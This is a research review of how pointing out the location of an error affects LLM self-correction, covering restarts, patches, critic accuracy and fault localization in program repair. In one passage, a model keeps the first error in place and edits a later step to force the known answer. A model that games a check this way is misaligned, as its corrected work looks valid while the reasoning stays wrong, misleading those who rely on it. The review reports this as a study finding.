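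The second step is weaker than it sounds. Across the five tasks combined, giving the model the true location of the mistake led to the right answer in about 403 of 1,524 wrong solutions, or 26 percent. Some of the rest probably stayed wrong because the model fixed the marked step and then made a new mistake later. Another round of backtracking might have caught these, but Tyen and colleagues left that for later work. PaLM 2 Unicorn scored 17 to 25 percent at finding mistakes, and a 26 percent correction rate isn't clearly better. The model seems to have been bad at both, so it's hard to see how the third step follows.

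In the second step, to "correct" an error means to continue the solution from the point before it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call the result unsurprising, because resampling from a correct prefix "requires only the same abilities as initial generation". Only the program that cuts the text uses the pointer. During backtracking, the model sees the problem and the beginning of a solution, but not the deleted step or any message that the step was wrong.

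Pointing to the first wrong step lets a model keep the correct steps before it. This saves the model from repeating steps it could mostly do anyway, but it doesn't help with the step that went wrong. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, except for step 6, which is harder and which it gets right with probability q. A fresh attempt succeeds with probability q × 0.95⁹, or 0.63q. A restart from step 6 keeps the five correct steps and succeeds with probability q × 0.95⁴, or 0.81q. The restart is about 1.3 times as likely to succeed, whatever q is. If q is 0.5, the chance of success rises from 32 to 41 percent. If q is 0.01, it stays below 1 percent either way. Supplying a correct step 6 raises the chance to 81 percent in both cases.

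Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made nearly this comparison in *InT*, using 334 olympiad-level problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had failed in all 128 attempts. The model compared its failed solution with a reference solution, picked out the first wrong step and wrote a replacement for it. It then continued from several different starting points.

| Where the model starts | Problems solved at least once | Correct attempts |
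|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| The steps before the mistake | 31 | 0.073% |
| The same steps and the mistake itself | 29 | 0.071% |
| The same steps and a replacement, written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| The same steps and a replacement, written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

Keeping the steps before the mistake didn't help. It did slightly worse than starting over and about as well as leaving the mistake in. The three lowest success rates rest on a few dozen correct attempts each, so their order means little, but all three are far below the 1.56 percent with a good replacement step. Replacements that the model wrote without the reference solution helped far less, so a large part of the benefit came from information about the right solution. Yang and colleagues threw out the few replacements that contained the final answer.

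These results support the objection for problems the model can't solve. They don't show that a clean prefix is useless on problems the model can sometimes solve, where giving the true location of the error doubled the number of corrections in some of Tyen and colleagues' tasks. The prefixes may also have been less clean than the human-labeled ones, since the model chose where to cut. Even an error-free prefix can commit the solution to an approach that doesn't work, which could be why starting over did slightly better.

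A better summary of the 2023 result is that the true location of an error reduces the computation a retry needs and makes it more likely to succeed, when the model already has a fair chance of getting that step right. This is useful for choosing where to restart a search, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can read "step 4 is wrong" and act on it.

### Restarting and patching

In a restart, the system deletes the output from the marked error onward, and the model continues from what is left. In a patch, the model sees the whole output with the error marked and rewrites it. For the pen problem, a restart at step 2 leaves only 3 × 12 = 36. A patch keeps all three steps visible, so the model has to change step 2 and also notice that step 3 divides the wrong number.

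Restarting from the first wrong step suits reasoning in which later steps depend on earlier ones, since most of the deleted text relies on the error anyway. It's wasteful for an essay with one wrong date in its second paragraph. A patch can leave the other paragraphs alone, but the error stays in the prompt, where it may influence the new version.

A wrong draft in the prompt can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems with and without wrong draft solutions in the prompt. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, and they told the models to check each draft before solving the problem. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a single wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9 to 17.5 percent. The drop was smaller for stronger models. On the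 same problems, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8 percent and GPT-5 fell from 88.8 to 88.1, although GPT-5 lost about six points on problems from the 2025 competition.

Accuracy still fell substantially on most benchmarks even when the prompt said the draft was wrong and warned the model not to copy it. Cheng and colleagues looked at how the drafts influenced new solutions in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Models that had seen a wrong draft produced solutions closer to it than models that started fresh, even when the prompt labeled the draft as wrong.

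This is only an indirect reason to expect restarting to work better than patching. The drafts were complete solutions with no location marked, and a marked location might tell the model which parts to distrust. One remedy that Cheng and colleagues tried bears more directly on the question. The model first wrote a general strategy without looking at the draft, then kept only the draft's useful and correct steps. On graduate-level science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 16.9 to 43.7 percent, close to the 47.0 percent it reached with no draft. On problems from the 2025 HMMT, another mathematics competition, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0 percent with filtered drafts, 80.4 with no draft, and 65.5 with a wrong one. These results suggest that good steps can be worth keeping once the bad ones are removed. However, the filtering relied on the model's own judgment, and it didn't help every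 model as much.

Direct tests of patching have found small gains from pointing to the error. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on rewriting wrong solutions. The model corrected 16.9 percent with no hint, 19.1 percent with a hint about the step, and 19.9 percent with the exact suspect words marked. A trained detector placed the marks, so some were false, but the paper describes the result as close to what true marks achieve. If so, the detector's mistakes explain little of why the gain was small, and true marks add only a few percentage points to the correction rate.

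The difference between three points here and more than twenty in Tyen and colleagues' swapping task could reflect the benefit of restarts, but the models, tasks and controls also differ, and random restarts in the older study already corrected 20 percent. Li similarly suggests that the self-generated hints that hurt two older models may have anchored them to their old reasoning.

Some systems combine restarting and patching. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that each step leads to the right answer. Their system, StepCo, finds the first step whose probability is below a threshold, gives the reviser that step's number and probability, and instructs it to keep the earlier steps and rewrite everything from that step on. The reviser rewrites as much as it would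 in a restart, but the old solution stays in the prompt, as it does in a patch.

After up to five rounds of revision on grade-school math, StepCo had changed 13.7 percent of all GPT-3.5's answers from wrong to right and 5.3 percent from right to wrong. Since GPT-3.5 started at 78.6 percent accuracy, StepCo corrected 64 percent of the wrong answers and broke about 7 percent of the right ones. At those rates, revision improves accuracy if the starting accuracy is below a break-even point near 90 percent. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers without the trained critic, it corrected 44 percent of the wrong ones and broke 18 percent of the right ones. That put the break-even point at about 71 percent, below GPT-3.5's starting accuracy, so revision made its results worse.

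StepCo also did better than generating ten complete solutions and keeping the one with the highest score, a comparison with plain retries that the 2023 study lacked. With GPT-4o, StepCo averaged 94.1 percent on eight math benchmarks, against 91.7 for the best of ten, and used 77.8 percent fewer tokens. But its trained critic decides whether to revise as well as where. Some of the gain must come from leaving right answers alone, and Wu and colleagues don't separate that from the benefit of locating the error.

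### Editing the model's answer in place

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets a user who can see the mistake correct it directly in the model's answer, instead of describing it, and delete whatever depends on it. The model then continues from the corrected text as if it had written the correction itself. For the pen problem, the user would change 34 to 32 in step 2 and delete step 3, and the model would write a new step 3. This method combines a restart from a clean prefix with a supplied correction, which is what made the difference in *InT*.

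Choi and colleagues compared in-place feedback with ordinary multi-turn feedback, in which the user sends a message about the mistake and the model rewrites its whole answer. To run thousands of cases, they replaced the user with GPT-5 mini, which had the answer key. It wrote a critique that pointed to the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. The model received this critique as a message in the ordinary condition, while a second GPT-5 mini agent used it to edit the answer in the in-place condition.

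A third condition helps separate the effects. The agent made the same kind of edit, but the model received the edited answer in a new message, with the whole conversation still in its prompt. The table shows accuracy after nine rounds of feedback on hard competition math (MATH-hard) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Ordinary feedback | Edited answer in a message | In-place feedback |
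|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-hard | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

In-place feedback scored highest in every row, but for different reasons. On GPQA, most of the improvement over ordinary feedback came from making the edit, and continuing directly from it added less. For Qwen on MATH-hard, the edit alone didn't help, and all of the improvement came from continuing without the old conversation. The GPQA figures come from 126 questions, so the smaller differences there could be due to chance. The scores are also cumulative, so they can't fall between rounds and don't show how often correct answers later became wrong.

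The accuracy gap between in-place and ordinary feedback widens gradually. After one round, Qwen's accuracy on MATH-hard was 71.4 percent with in-place feedback and 68.4 percent with ordinary feedback. In an ordinary conversation, old mistakes and corrections accumulate and lengthen the prompt. By the ninth round, Qwen processed about 13,400 input tokens per problem and generated 1,500 output tokens, compared with 1,500 input and 190 output tokens when the edits were made in place.

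Larger models gained less. Gemma 3 27B started at 78.2 percent on MATH-hard and reached 92.4 percent after four rounds of in-place feedback, compared with 91.0 percent with ordinary feedback. The gap was wider on GPQA, with 58.7 percent for in-place feedback and 51.6 percent for ordinary feedback. Choi and colleagues also tested logic puzzles whose answers are grids, so they could check each cell separately. On these puzzles, the larger models generally kept fewer of their correct cells from round to round with in-place feedback than with ordinary feedback, but they corrected more of the cells that the feedback hadn't mentioned.

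Another test removed the suggested fix, so the feedback only identified the wrong part. In-place feedback still scored higher, but both methods did far worse. On GPQA, Qwen reached 23.0 percent with in-place feedback and 15.9 percent with ordinary feedback, compared with 69.0 and 46.0 when the feedback included a fix. Removing the wrong passage helped, but on these hard questions the model usually couldn't supply the missing step. *InT* found the same pattern with a different model and a different kind of problem.

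Another model judged only 40.6 percent of the simulated editor's edits on MATH-hard to be appropriate. The editor often made only part of the suggested fix or deleted sound reasoning along with the bad. Choi and colleagues expect people to edit more cleanly and to benefit more. They also had 15 people, each of whom had written at least one paper in English, revise a model's summaries of papers they knew well. The participants rated in-place editing above ordinary feedback on all five questions, with the largest difference in how tired they felt. They gave the highest ratings to mixing the two freely, and several said they first restructured the summary through messages and then fixed details by hand. Their main complaint about in-place editing was that it offered little help when they could see that something was wrong but didn't know how to fix it.

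## Who finds the error, and what counts as its location

In most of the experiments with large gains, the error's location came from human labels, an answer key or a reference solution. A system in everyday use has none of these, so a model has to find the error. Tyen and colleagues concluded in 2023 that models were bad at this. Samanta and colleagues argue that this is partly because a continuous passage of reasoning is hard to divide into steps once it has been written.

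### Generating one thought at a time

The Thought-ICS method has the model write its solution one thought at a time. Each thought is a short paragraph containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. The system stops the model at each blank line, adds the new paragraph to the solution and calls the model again to continue.

If the final answer is wrong, the system numbers the thoughts and asks the model for the first one it can't justify from the problem and the earlier thoughts. It instructs the model to look for the thought where the error began, not where it became visible, and not to solve the problem again. The system then restarts the solution from that point and can repeat the process up to ten times.

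In the main experiment, an oracle told the model when its answer was wrong but never where. Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six benchmarks covering math, science and common sense, with 540 problems in all. Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. (The Samanta and colleagues conference abstract gives an older figure of 20 to 40.)

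For comparison, the system joined the same thoughts into one text and asked the model to quote the words where the error began. The eight models started with a total of 2,100 wrong answers. They corrected 42 percent of these when the thoughts were numbered and 32 percent when they had to quote the error.

Samanta and colleagues also checked whether the text remaining after each cut was a clean prefix, free of any error. With numbered thoughts, between 36 and 90 percent of the models' attempts to locate the error left a clean prefix, and the larger models did better. With quotations, the range was 17 to 67 percent.

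Much of that difference comes from answers the program couldn't use. These made up 26.9 percent of answers in the quotation condition, mainly because the quoted words didn't match the text, compared with 0.8 percent of the answers that gave a number. When both methods produced a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed past the first error 25 percent of the time with numbers and 30 percent with quotations. Smaller models showed no clear difference. Numbering the steps therefore makes pointers much more likely to be usable, but only slightly more accurate.

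Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer from a clean prefix as from one that still contained an error. I wouldn't attribute all of that to the clean prefix, because if a model can find its own mistake on a problem, it can probably also solve that problem on another try.

The main result also lacks a control in which the models get the same oracle verdicts and the same ten attempts but have to start over each time. This matters most for the three multiple-choice benchmarks, where repeated verdicts alone can lead a model to the right option. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy rose by 32 points on the multiple-choice GPQA and by 17 points on the AIME competition problems, which aren't multiple choice.

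The reference locations are uncertain too, because they came from three Claude models instead of people. Samanta and colleagues used the step that at least two of the three chose, or the median if all three differed. The three agreed exactly on 68 percent of solutions and came within one step of each other on 79 percent. Since one company makes all three, they may also make some of the same mistakes. The comparison between numbers and quotations should still hold, but the absolute rates are less certain.

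### Finding errors without an oracle

Without the oracle, the model has to judge its own answers before it looks for an error in them. In this setting, Thought-ICS corrected 10.8 percent of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9 percent of the initially right ones wrong. At these rates, revision raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below about 73 percent.

The models also became worse at recognizing right answers in later rounds, partly because a right answer that passes the check leaves the loop. The right answers in later rounds are therefore those the model has trouble recognizing, along with newly corrected ones. Whatever the cause, each extra round puts right answers at greater risk.

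Plain Thought-ICS throws away the model's reasons for rejecting an answer and for blaming a particular step. Another version keeps both in the prompt while the model writes its new continuation. It also uses a different check, in which the model writes questions about the solution and answers them without seeing the solution. With this check, keeping the reasons increased GPT-OSS-120B's gain from 12.0 to 22.2 points but turned Llama 3B's gain of 3.1 points into a loss of 0.4.

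GPT-OSS-120B's results on AIME suggest that reasons can matter more than true verdicts. With true verdicts but no reasons, the model's score rose from 32 to 59 percent. With its own verdicts and its reasons kept in the prompt, it rose from 28 to 83 percent. However, the experiment had turned off the model's usual hidden reasoning. Its first answers averaged about 530 tokens, and its checks added about 10,000 per problem, so much of the gain may have come from the chance to reason at greater length.

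Self-Refine, which critiques the answer and rewrites all of it, reached 78 percent on the same problems. Across all six benchmarks, the version of Thought-ICS with reasons beat Self-Refine by 2.4 points on GPT-OSS-120B, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.2 to 5.0. The advantage was 3.7 points for both Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, where Self-Refine barely helped, and the other five models showed no clear advantage. When a model has to find its own errors, restarting from the error seems modestly better than critiquing and rewriting the whole answer, but only for some models.

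### How well current models locate errors

To name the first wrong step, a critic has to judge that step and every step before it correctly. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 on artificial reasoning problems with 7 to 10 steps. It judged 94.1 percent of steps correctly but found the first error only 82.5 percent of the time. That is roughly what one would expect if its mistakes were independent, since a critic with that accuracy would judge three steps in a row correctly 83 percent of the time, and six in a row 69 percent.

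Seeing a correct solution only modestly improves a model's ability to locate an error. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models wrong step-by-step solutions and asked for the first wrong step, with and without a reference solution. The reference raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54.5 to 63.6 percent on grade-school problems and from 39.3 to 43.7 percent on harder ones.

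A reference solution often takes a different route from the wrong solution, so their steps don't line up. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first correct the wrong solution, using the reference and changing as little as possible. Comparing the corrected version with the original brought GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the error to 49.4 percent on the harder problems and raised Llama 3 70B's from 49.5 to 61.3 percent on the easier ones. The method made Qwen2.5-72B-Math less accurate, as it often left the first error in place and changed a later step to reach the known answer. That model was good at solving the problems, but in general a model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to its ability to find the error in another solution.

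Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are better. The best-known test of this skill is ProcessBench, a set of math solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step or recorded that there was none. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the flawed solutions and on the sound ones, so a model that calls every solution wrong scores zero. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares models on this test, and the top score is 87.9, from o1-mini, a 2024 model. It found the first error in 88.9 percent of flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 74.8 percent of flawed solutions to the hardest olympiad problems. The comparison doesn't include any of the leading models of 2026.

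Harder tests with more recent models give a better idea. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by leading models to recent olympiad problems, with every step graded by mathematicians. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The Hard2Verify figures below are harmonic means, like those for ProcessBench. The AdvancedMathBench figures are the share of invalid proofs that the model rejected, and the last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation and location of the error also matched the experts'.

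| Test | Model | Detects an error | Also locates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Hard2Verify | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Hard2Verify | Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| AdvancedMathBench | GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| AdvancedMathBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| AdvancedMathBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |

In every row, critics recognize that an output is wrong more often than they correctly identify the error, but the size of the gap varies. Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, it was nearly always right about the reason. GPT-5.5 caught almost twice as many, but in about a quarter of its correct rejections it described the error wrongly or incompletely. It also rejected 21 percent of the valid proofs, compared with 4 percent for Claude. A system that acts on every reported error might do better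 with Claude, the more cautious critic, at least if most of the system's outputs are right to begin with.

Long agent runs are harder still. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name the decisive mistake in 126 failed runs by groups of agents. GPT-5.5 named the right step 45.2 percent of the time, against 11.9 percent for random choice. The newest models tested, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45 and 50 percent. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may have hidden some of the evidence. Even so, they scored higher than the methods in two 2025 studies listed in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). The best method in the study that these runs come from found the right step 14.2 percent of the time, and a method published later that year reached 36.2 percent.

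Tyen and colleagues estimated that, for a model that gets half its answers right, restarts do more good than harm once about 60 to 70 percent of pointers are correct. By 2024, strong models had passed that threshold on school and competition math. They are near or below it on advanced proofs, and still below it on agent runs. So in some areas a system can now get useful pointers without an oracle, though the threshold comes from one old model and is only a rough guide.

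Human labels have limits too. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three people mark the first error in solutions to science and logic problems. When the three disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their minds, in up to two rounds. The researchers still discarded about 15 percent of the solutions, mostly because there was no majority or because the annotators found no error in a solution with a wrong answer. All three agreed on 76.4 percent of the remaining solutions. Some of this disagreement must come from carelessness or lack of knowledge, but some errors don't have one obvious location.

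### Missing steps and wrong plans

"Step 2 is wrong" assumes that the error is something on the page. Suppose the solution to the pen problem had left out the subtraction:

1. 3 × 12 = 36
2. 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5

Both calculations are right. An annotator looking for the first error would have to choose step 2, since it divides pens that are no longer there. But a reviser told only that "step 2 is wrong" will probably check the division and find nothing wrong. Telling it that "something is missing between steps 1 and 2" would be more useful.

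Srivatsa and colleagues give a similar example, in which a solution works out the number of kitchens in each part of a space station but never the total for the whole station. The omission is visible in the minimally corrected version, which has a line that the original lacks. In proofs, the missing piece is often a justification. Pandit and colleagues mark a step as wrong if it relies on a claim that the proof hasn't properly supported, so they locate the error at the step that needed the support.

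A restart handles omissions better than a patch does. If the system deletes step 2, the model gets another chance to write the subtraction, even if it doesn't know the subtraction was missing. But an essay that never considers the other side of the argument may have no particular gap to name. A holistic critique such as "The essay ignores the main objection" describes that fault better than a pointer to any one paragraph would.

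A wrong plan can produce a solution in which every calculation is correct. In one problem from the Thought-ICS experiments, Qwen 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. It set up the vectors correctly, but in step 3 it chose a method that doesn't give the distance. After the oracle rejected its answer, the model identified step 4, where it had started applying the method, as the error. It deleted step 4, kept the method, and got another wrong answer. It switched to a different method and found the correct distance, 7, only when it identified step 3 as the error.

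Models seem to make this mistake often. Srivatsa and colleagues found that when a solution was based on a misunderstanding of the question, models placed the error much later than it occurred. They did not do this for errors in calculation or unit conversion.

When a solution states its plan, as this one did, feedback can point to that sentence. Many solutions start calculating without stating a plan. The best place to restart is then the first step that belongs to the wrong plan, but a reviser that sees the whole solution needs more than the step number. The comment "This works out the length of the wrong vector" is more accurate because it describes the whole solution, and no single step is at fault.

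### Causes, symptoms and errors that spread

In the original pen solution, the odd quarter of a pen in step 3 comes from the mistake in step 2. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the point where an error enters a solution from the point where it becomes visible. A critic that reads forward and stops at the first step it can't accept may find where the error becomes visible instead of where it entered.

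Their system checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it supports the next step. If a step passes the first check and fails the second, the error could be in that step, in the next one, or inside a step that does several things at once. The system then splits the suspect part of the solution into smaller pieces and compares the possible origins of the error. Wang and colleagues also prove that no method relying only on the first check can always find the earliest sign of trouble, because two solutions can be identical under that check and differ in what follows.

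Zhang and colleagues measured how much seeing the rest of a solution helps a critic locate the first error. A critic that judged each step without the later ones put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6 percent of cases. With the later steps, the figure fell to 15.7 percent. They attribute much of the improvement to detours. A model often tries an idea, finds that it fails and changes course, and a critic that can't see this correction marks the detour as the first error. This is a good reason to let a solution finish before looking for the mistake, even though waiting takes some computation.

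The problem is worse with agents. A program that crashes at least stops near the fault, but an agent can carry on for many steps after a bad decision, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. If the critic knows both where the error was made and where it shows up, it can give both locations, as in "the fraction in step 3 comes from step 2." If it knows only the symptom, it can say "the answer can't be a fraction of a pen," which is true and gives the reviser something to trace back, whereas "step 3 is wrong" would send the reviser to a correct division.

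Step 3 correctly divides a wrong number, and conventions differ on whether that counts as an error. Sun and colleagues mark only the first error in each solution because they consider such cases too ambiguous to label. Pandit and colleagues count every step that rests on a mistake as wrong. The choice doesn't matter for a restart, since the system deletes all the later steps anyway. For a patch, the most useful feedback would name step 2 as the error and list step 3 as a step to redo.

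The first error may also be a minor one. Kong and colleagues found that model-written proofs often contain a small slip, such as a mistake in notation, before the error that invalidates the argument. Their experts therefore read each proof to the end and recorded both the errors that a minor correction would fix and the first fatal one. Feedback that located only the slip would be accurate, but a model that revised the proof using only that feedback would still have an invalid proof.

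Other errors no longer need fixing because the agent has already recovered from them. The critic in *ExComm* (2026), a system in which several agents work on the same task, records the step where an error occurs and any later step where the agent recovers from it. In Tyen and colleagues' experiment, knowing about such recoveries could have prevented restarts from making right answers wrong.

### More than one place to fix

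Some errors are contradictions between two passages. If a meeting summary puts the launch on Tuesday in one paragraph and on Wednesday in another, the critic can see that something is wrong without knowing which day is right. The critic should then point to both sentences, because pointing to only one amounts to guessing which day is wrong.

Other errors can be fixed in more than one place. Suppose a proof assumes in step 2 that a function is continuous, which the problem doesn't state, and uses this in step 6. The reviser could prove continuity after step 2 or find an argument for step 6 that doesn't need it. A critic that names step 6 may disagree with the reference label and still lead to a correct proof. Bugs in programs can also have valid repairs on different lines. Scores that require an exact match with one label therefore probably understate how useful some pointers are.

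How precisely an error must be located depends on how the system uses the location. If the model restarts from the indicated step, that step can be the error itself or any step before it. Pointing two steps too early only makes the model repeat two steps, but pointing one step too late leaves the error in place. If a reviser patches the indicated step instead, pointing too early may lead it to change a sound step.

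Some faults have no single location. A circular proof assumes in one step what it concludes in another, even though each step may follow from the one before. A critic could name the step where the assumption enters, but the reviser can't repair the proof by changing that step alone, because the rest of the argument depends on the assumption. The critic can prompt the reviser to look for a different argument by saying that the proof assumes its own conclusion.

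## Pointing to the faulty line in code

Errors in code are easier to locate and check than errors in proofs or essays. Running a test shows whether the program passes or fails. When a program crashes, the error message gives a line number, although the mistake is often somewhere else. Once developers have fixed a bug, their patch shows which lines they changed. Researchers can give a model any of this information, let it revise the program, and rerun the tests to see whether the revision works.

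Suppose the pen problem were a short program whose second line subtracts 2 pens instead of 4. A test that checks for 4 pens per person fails because the result is 4.25. If a later line accepts only whole numbers, the program crashes there, and the error message gives that line's number. The developers' patch would change the second line.

A patch can pass the tests and still be wrong, but most studies of program repair count a passing patch as a success because checking thousands of patches by hand would take too long.

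### Fault localization, pipelines and agents

In software engineering, fault localization is the search for the code that caused a failure. The result can be a file, a function or a line, and finding the right file is usually much easier than finding the right line.

Older methods compare the code that runs in failing tests with the code that runs in passing ones. An early method called Tarantula gives each line a score of f/(f + p), where f is the share of failing tests that run the line and p is the share of passing tests that run it. A line that runs in every failing test and a tenth of the passing ones scores 1/1.1, or about 0.91, while a line that runs in every test scores 0.5. Newer methods have a language model read the bug report or the failing test and trace the problem through the code. Both kinds of method usually produce a ranked list of suspicious places, which researchers compare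 with the places the developers changed.

Some repair systems are pipelines, which always select suspicious code, have a model write a patch for it, and test the patch, in that order. The model gets only the selected code, so a wrong selection usually makes the repair fail. An agent instead chooses each action as it goes. It can search, read and edit any of a project's files, run tests, and try something else if they fail, so it can still look elsewhere when it is given a list of suspicious places.

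### Early results from pipelines

In *InferFix*, Jin, Shi and colleagues (2023) built a pipeline at Microsoft around Infer, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it. Infer reported the type of bug and the line where it could cause a failure, and a version of OpenAI's Codex trained on bug fixes wrote the patch. Naming the type of bug raised the share of correct fixes by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the programming language and the type of bug. Marking the location as well added 0.6 to 2.5 points, and including related code from the same file added another 2.2 to 5.4.

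The markers could add little information because the model already had the one method that contained the bug. Infer also marks the line where the failure would occur, and the repair may involve other lines. Scoring was strict as well, counting a fix only if it exactly matched the developers' own.

*MDEVAL* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 1,300 faulty programs in 20 programming languages. It reports that models fixed significantly more programs when they were given the bug's location as well as the code. But most models were worse at locating bugs than at fixing them. GPT-4o picked the faulty snippet out of four options 56.1 percent of the time, yet it fixed 67.5 percent of the programs. One likely reason is that the main repair test included a description of what the program should do, which a model can use to rewrite a short program without identifying the bug.

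### Marking the line and showing the failing test

*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) compared marking the faulty code with giving something close to a plain verdict. It used 100 bugs in each of four programming languages, each fixable by changing a single function. In the basic version of the prompt, six models were given the faulty function and told that it contained a bug. A second version added the comment "TODO: Fix here:" before each passage that the developers had changed. A third version left out the comment and added the failing test with its error message.

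The table gives the share of attempts that passed the tests, averaged over the six models.

| Language | Function only | Faulty lines marked | Failing test added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 14.7% | 19.2% | 35.0% |
| JavaScript | 7.5% | 16.7% | 34.6% |
| PHP | 16.1% | 14.5% | 35.2% |
| Python | 6.5% | 8.5% | 33.4% |

Marking the faulty lines more than doubled the success rate in JavaScript and helped somewhat in Java. In PHP, four of the six models did worse with the lines marked. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell from 21.1 to 14.4 percent, while another model's barely changed. There is no obvious reason why PHP should be different, and with 100 bugs per language, the small average drop could be chance. In Python, many patches failed because of wrong indentation, which marking the faulty lines doesn't prevent.

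The failing test helped far more in every language, probably because it shows what the function is supposed to do. In the pen program, a model told only that the second line is wrong can't work out how many pens to subtract. A test with an expected result of 4 pens per person gives it enough information to do so.

The marked lines came from the developers' patches, so they were correct. For the Java bugs, Campos and colleagues also tried FLACOCO, a tool that uses test coverage to rank how suspicious code is, and gave the models its top three functions. These included the right function for only 28 of the 100 bugs. The success rate fell from 19.0 to 2.8 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 15.0 to 3.6 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini.

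For the other 72 bugs, the prompt didn't contain the function that needed fixing, so a correct patch was practically impossible. Even when the right function was on the list, the models did about 5.5 points worse, presumably because they had to choose between three candidates. So much of the harm came from omitting the right code, which is a different problem from misleading a model that has it.

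### Pointing within code the model can already see

Newer models can read whole files, so a pipeline can point to a line without hiding the rest. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested this with GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real bug reports from Python projects. The model attempted each task once under each of 61 conditions, and the true bug locations came from the developers' patches. Whenever the prompt included code, it contained the full text of the selected files. Functions and lines were only listed as places to look, so adding them directed the model to specific code without much changing what it could read.

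| What the prompt contained besides the bug report | Tasks fixed out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Faulty files | 281 |
| Faulty files, with the faulty lines listed | 282 |
| Faulty files, with the faulty functions listed | 295 |
| Faulty files, with the faulty functions and lines listed | 299 |
| Faulty and related files | 303 |
| Faulty and related files, with the faulty functions and lines listed | 312 |
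| Faulty and related files, with faulty and related functions and the faulty lines listed | 317 |

The jump from 18 to 281 is mostly because a model can't patch code it wasn't given. Once the model had the faulty files, listing the exact lines added one fix. Sepidband and colleagues made the same comparison with 12 combinations of files and functions. The effect of listing the exact faulty lines ranged from 12 fewer fixes to 9 more, with an average of zero. Since the model made only one attempt per condition, many of these differences could be noise.

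Providing more files helped more consistently. In 19 of 20 matched comparisons, GPT-5 mini fixed more tasks when given related files along with the faulty ones than when given the faulty files alone. Another model used the true fault locations to choose the related files, so a system without those locations would probably choose less well.

Widening the list of lines often led to fewer fixes. Adding up to ten lines on either side of each faulty line led to about three fewer fixes on average than listing no lines, and 21 fewer in the worst case. Adding the lines that affect the faulty ones, or are affected by them, led to a similar drop. However, neither addition was significantly worse than listing the faulty lines alone.

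Two of the bugs show how extra context can help or hurt. In one, a function in the web framework Django wrongly rejected some database fields whose values were unique. Given only the faulty file, GPT-5 mini wrote its own incomplete check for uniqueness. Given related files as well, it found and used Django's existing check.

The other bug was in SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, which ignored the third coordinate when it measured the distance between a point in a plane and a point in space. When only the faulty function was listed, the model correctly treated the missing coordinate as zero. When related geometry functions were listed as well, it treated such points as impossible to compare and made the program raise an error.

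### Repairs that fail at the right location

Better localization can improve a repair pipeline, though a large gain in localization accuracy may produce only a small gain in repairs. *RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve the localization stages of the repair pipeline Agentless. The model explains what each candidate file or function does and how it might relate to the bug, then ranks the candidates based on these explanations.

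On SWE-bench Verified, better file rankings raised the number of fixes from 258 to 279. When the method was applied to functions as well, the system selected exactly the right functions in 69 percent of tasks, up from 41 percent, but this added only 12 more fixes, for a total of 291. Localization at both levels raised the fix rate by 6.6 percentage points and made the system 3.7 times as expensive to run, at about $4.40 per task.

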